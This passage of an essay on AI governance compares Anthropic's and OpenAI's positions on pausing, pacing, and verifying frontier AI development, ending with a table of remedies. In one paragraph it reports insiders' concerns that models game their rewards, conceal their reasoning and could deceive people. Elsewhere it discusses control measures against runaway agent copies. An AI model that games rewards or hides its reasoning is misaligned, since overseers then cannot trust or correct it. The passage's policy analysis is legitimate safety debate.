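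Amodei responds to the worry about competition by arguing that companies also compete on safety. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that are a small burden compared with losing good researchers. It seems much less likely to persuade a company to give up its place at the frontier. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to be careful and to race towards superintelligence.

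### Slowing down, stopping or opening up

Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expects it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change who is in the lead.

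Amodei sounds less open to a pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls pacing, in which developers would keep training models but take longer to align and test them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. thezvi points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves them out, and would like Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable.

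OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment and find ways for people to remain part of the process. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to protect computer systems and respond to rogue agents. But he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In a joint post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that they also reject a gradual handover of control to AI, whether accidental or intentional.

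Both companies would leave the most important decisions with a few developers, at least until governments step in. Jeremy Howard objects to this. In a thread that Willison quotes, he wants to open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible". He is concerned about the imbalance of power, and Altman partly agrees, listing too much power in one laboratory among the ways AI could go badly.

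Opening self-improvement to everyone would spread power, but it would mostly give up on using permission to slow AI development. Suppose three developers could each build a dangerous successor, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is 73%, but with twenty such developers it falls to 12%. Howard's proposal therefore addresses the danger of one company dominating everyone else better than it addresses the danger of losing control of AI. It is more convincing to someone who doubts that a few companies would use their head start well, or who expects wide access to help defenders as much as attackers.

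On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI question whether their strongest unreleased models are safe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Outsiders can't check these accounts because the models are secret.

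The employees have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little to slow the development of successors, which depends on internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Two other proposals differ more from the companies' positions. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want developers to aim for better joint research by people and AI instead of self-improvement by AI alone. People would take part from the first idea to the experiments, so they would be more likely to understand the result. But if people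 slowed the research, a competitor could get ahead by leaving them out.

### What each remedy would repair

The proposals in this debate address different weaknesses in the four-premise argument, and most would leave at least one premise as weak as before.

| Remedy | Premise it would mainly repair | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copies | Control of computing power | Software refuses to start more agents or instances than people have approved |
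| Staged growth of agent populations | Control of computing power, and understanding | Developers learn how larger groups behave before they run them |
| Chip controls and better protection of weights | Control of computing power | Fewer outsiders can run the most capable models |
| Approval for each model generation | Need for an approved training run | Major post-training counts as well as the main run |
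| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Understanding | People have time to test the model first |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Understanding | Someone without a stake in the release checks the evidence |
| Shared limits with outside verification | Freedom to refuse | A cautious company doesn't fall behind by stopping |

Limits on copies are the simplest remedy and work well against an agent that launches more subagents than anyone intended, but they don't constrain people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Crawley and Tanaka propose staged growth, which they call population pacing. This is more demanding because a developer would have to keep its deployments below the size at which a group could sustain its own growth. To do so, it would have to measure how many agents could run on captured machines and how quickly defenders shut them down.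 Testing large groups is also expensive.

Requiring approval for each generation works only if someone defines a generation. A rule that covered only main runs would miss a model like GPT-5.2, and a rule that covered every fine-tuning run would overwhelm the approvers. OpenAI's safety cases for selected reinforcement learning runs are a sensible compromise, although OpenAI selects the runs.

Waiting periods are easier to define. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for frontier models, and Amodei proposes legislation requiring 60 to 90 days. If every model had to wait before it could help build the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 such steps a year, however fast research became, and a 90-day rule would allow four. The shorter wait barely matters at today's pace, since Anthropic releases about five Opus models a year, but it would matter if AI cut development to a few weeks. During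 either wait, the company could still improve the harness and use older models to work on the successor.

Evaluators inside a company could check whether it follows its own rules. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's and to assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement, but thezvi reports that evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can only report what they find, but Amodei's legislative plan, as Common Dreams describes it, would add independent testing and let the government block unsafe models.

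Shared limits would help most with competition. Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity to measure progress. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself concedes that reasoning before answering makes models drastically more capable without improving their perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, and Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures. Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

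OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, named anyone to check compliance or said what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Agreements between rivals also raise legal problems. According to Inc. Russia, Altman has said a slowdown should not look like collusion between the leading laboratories or shut out their competitors. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least settle how to measure progress.

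Verification between countries would be harder still. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that a developer who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Countries have verified limits on other dangerous technologies, such as the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the systems and the trust took decades, and at its current pace Anthropic could produce about 50 more Opus models in one decade.
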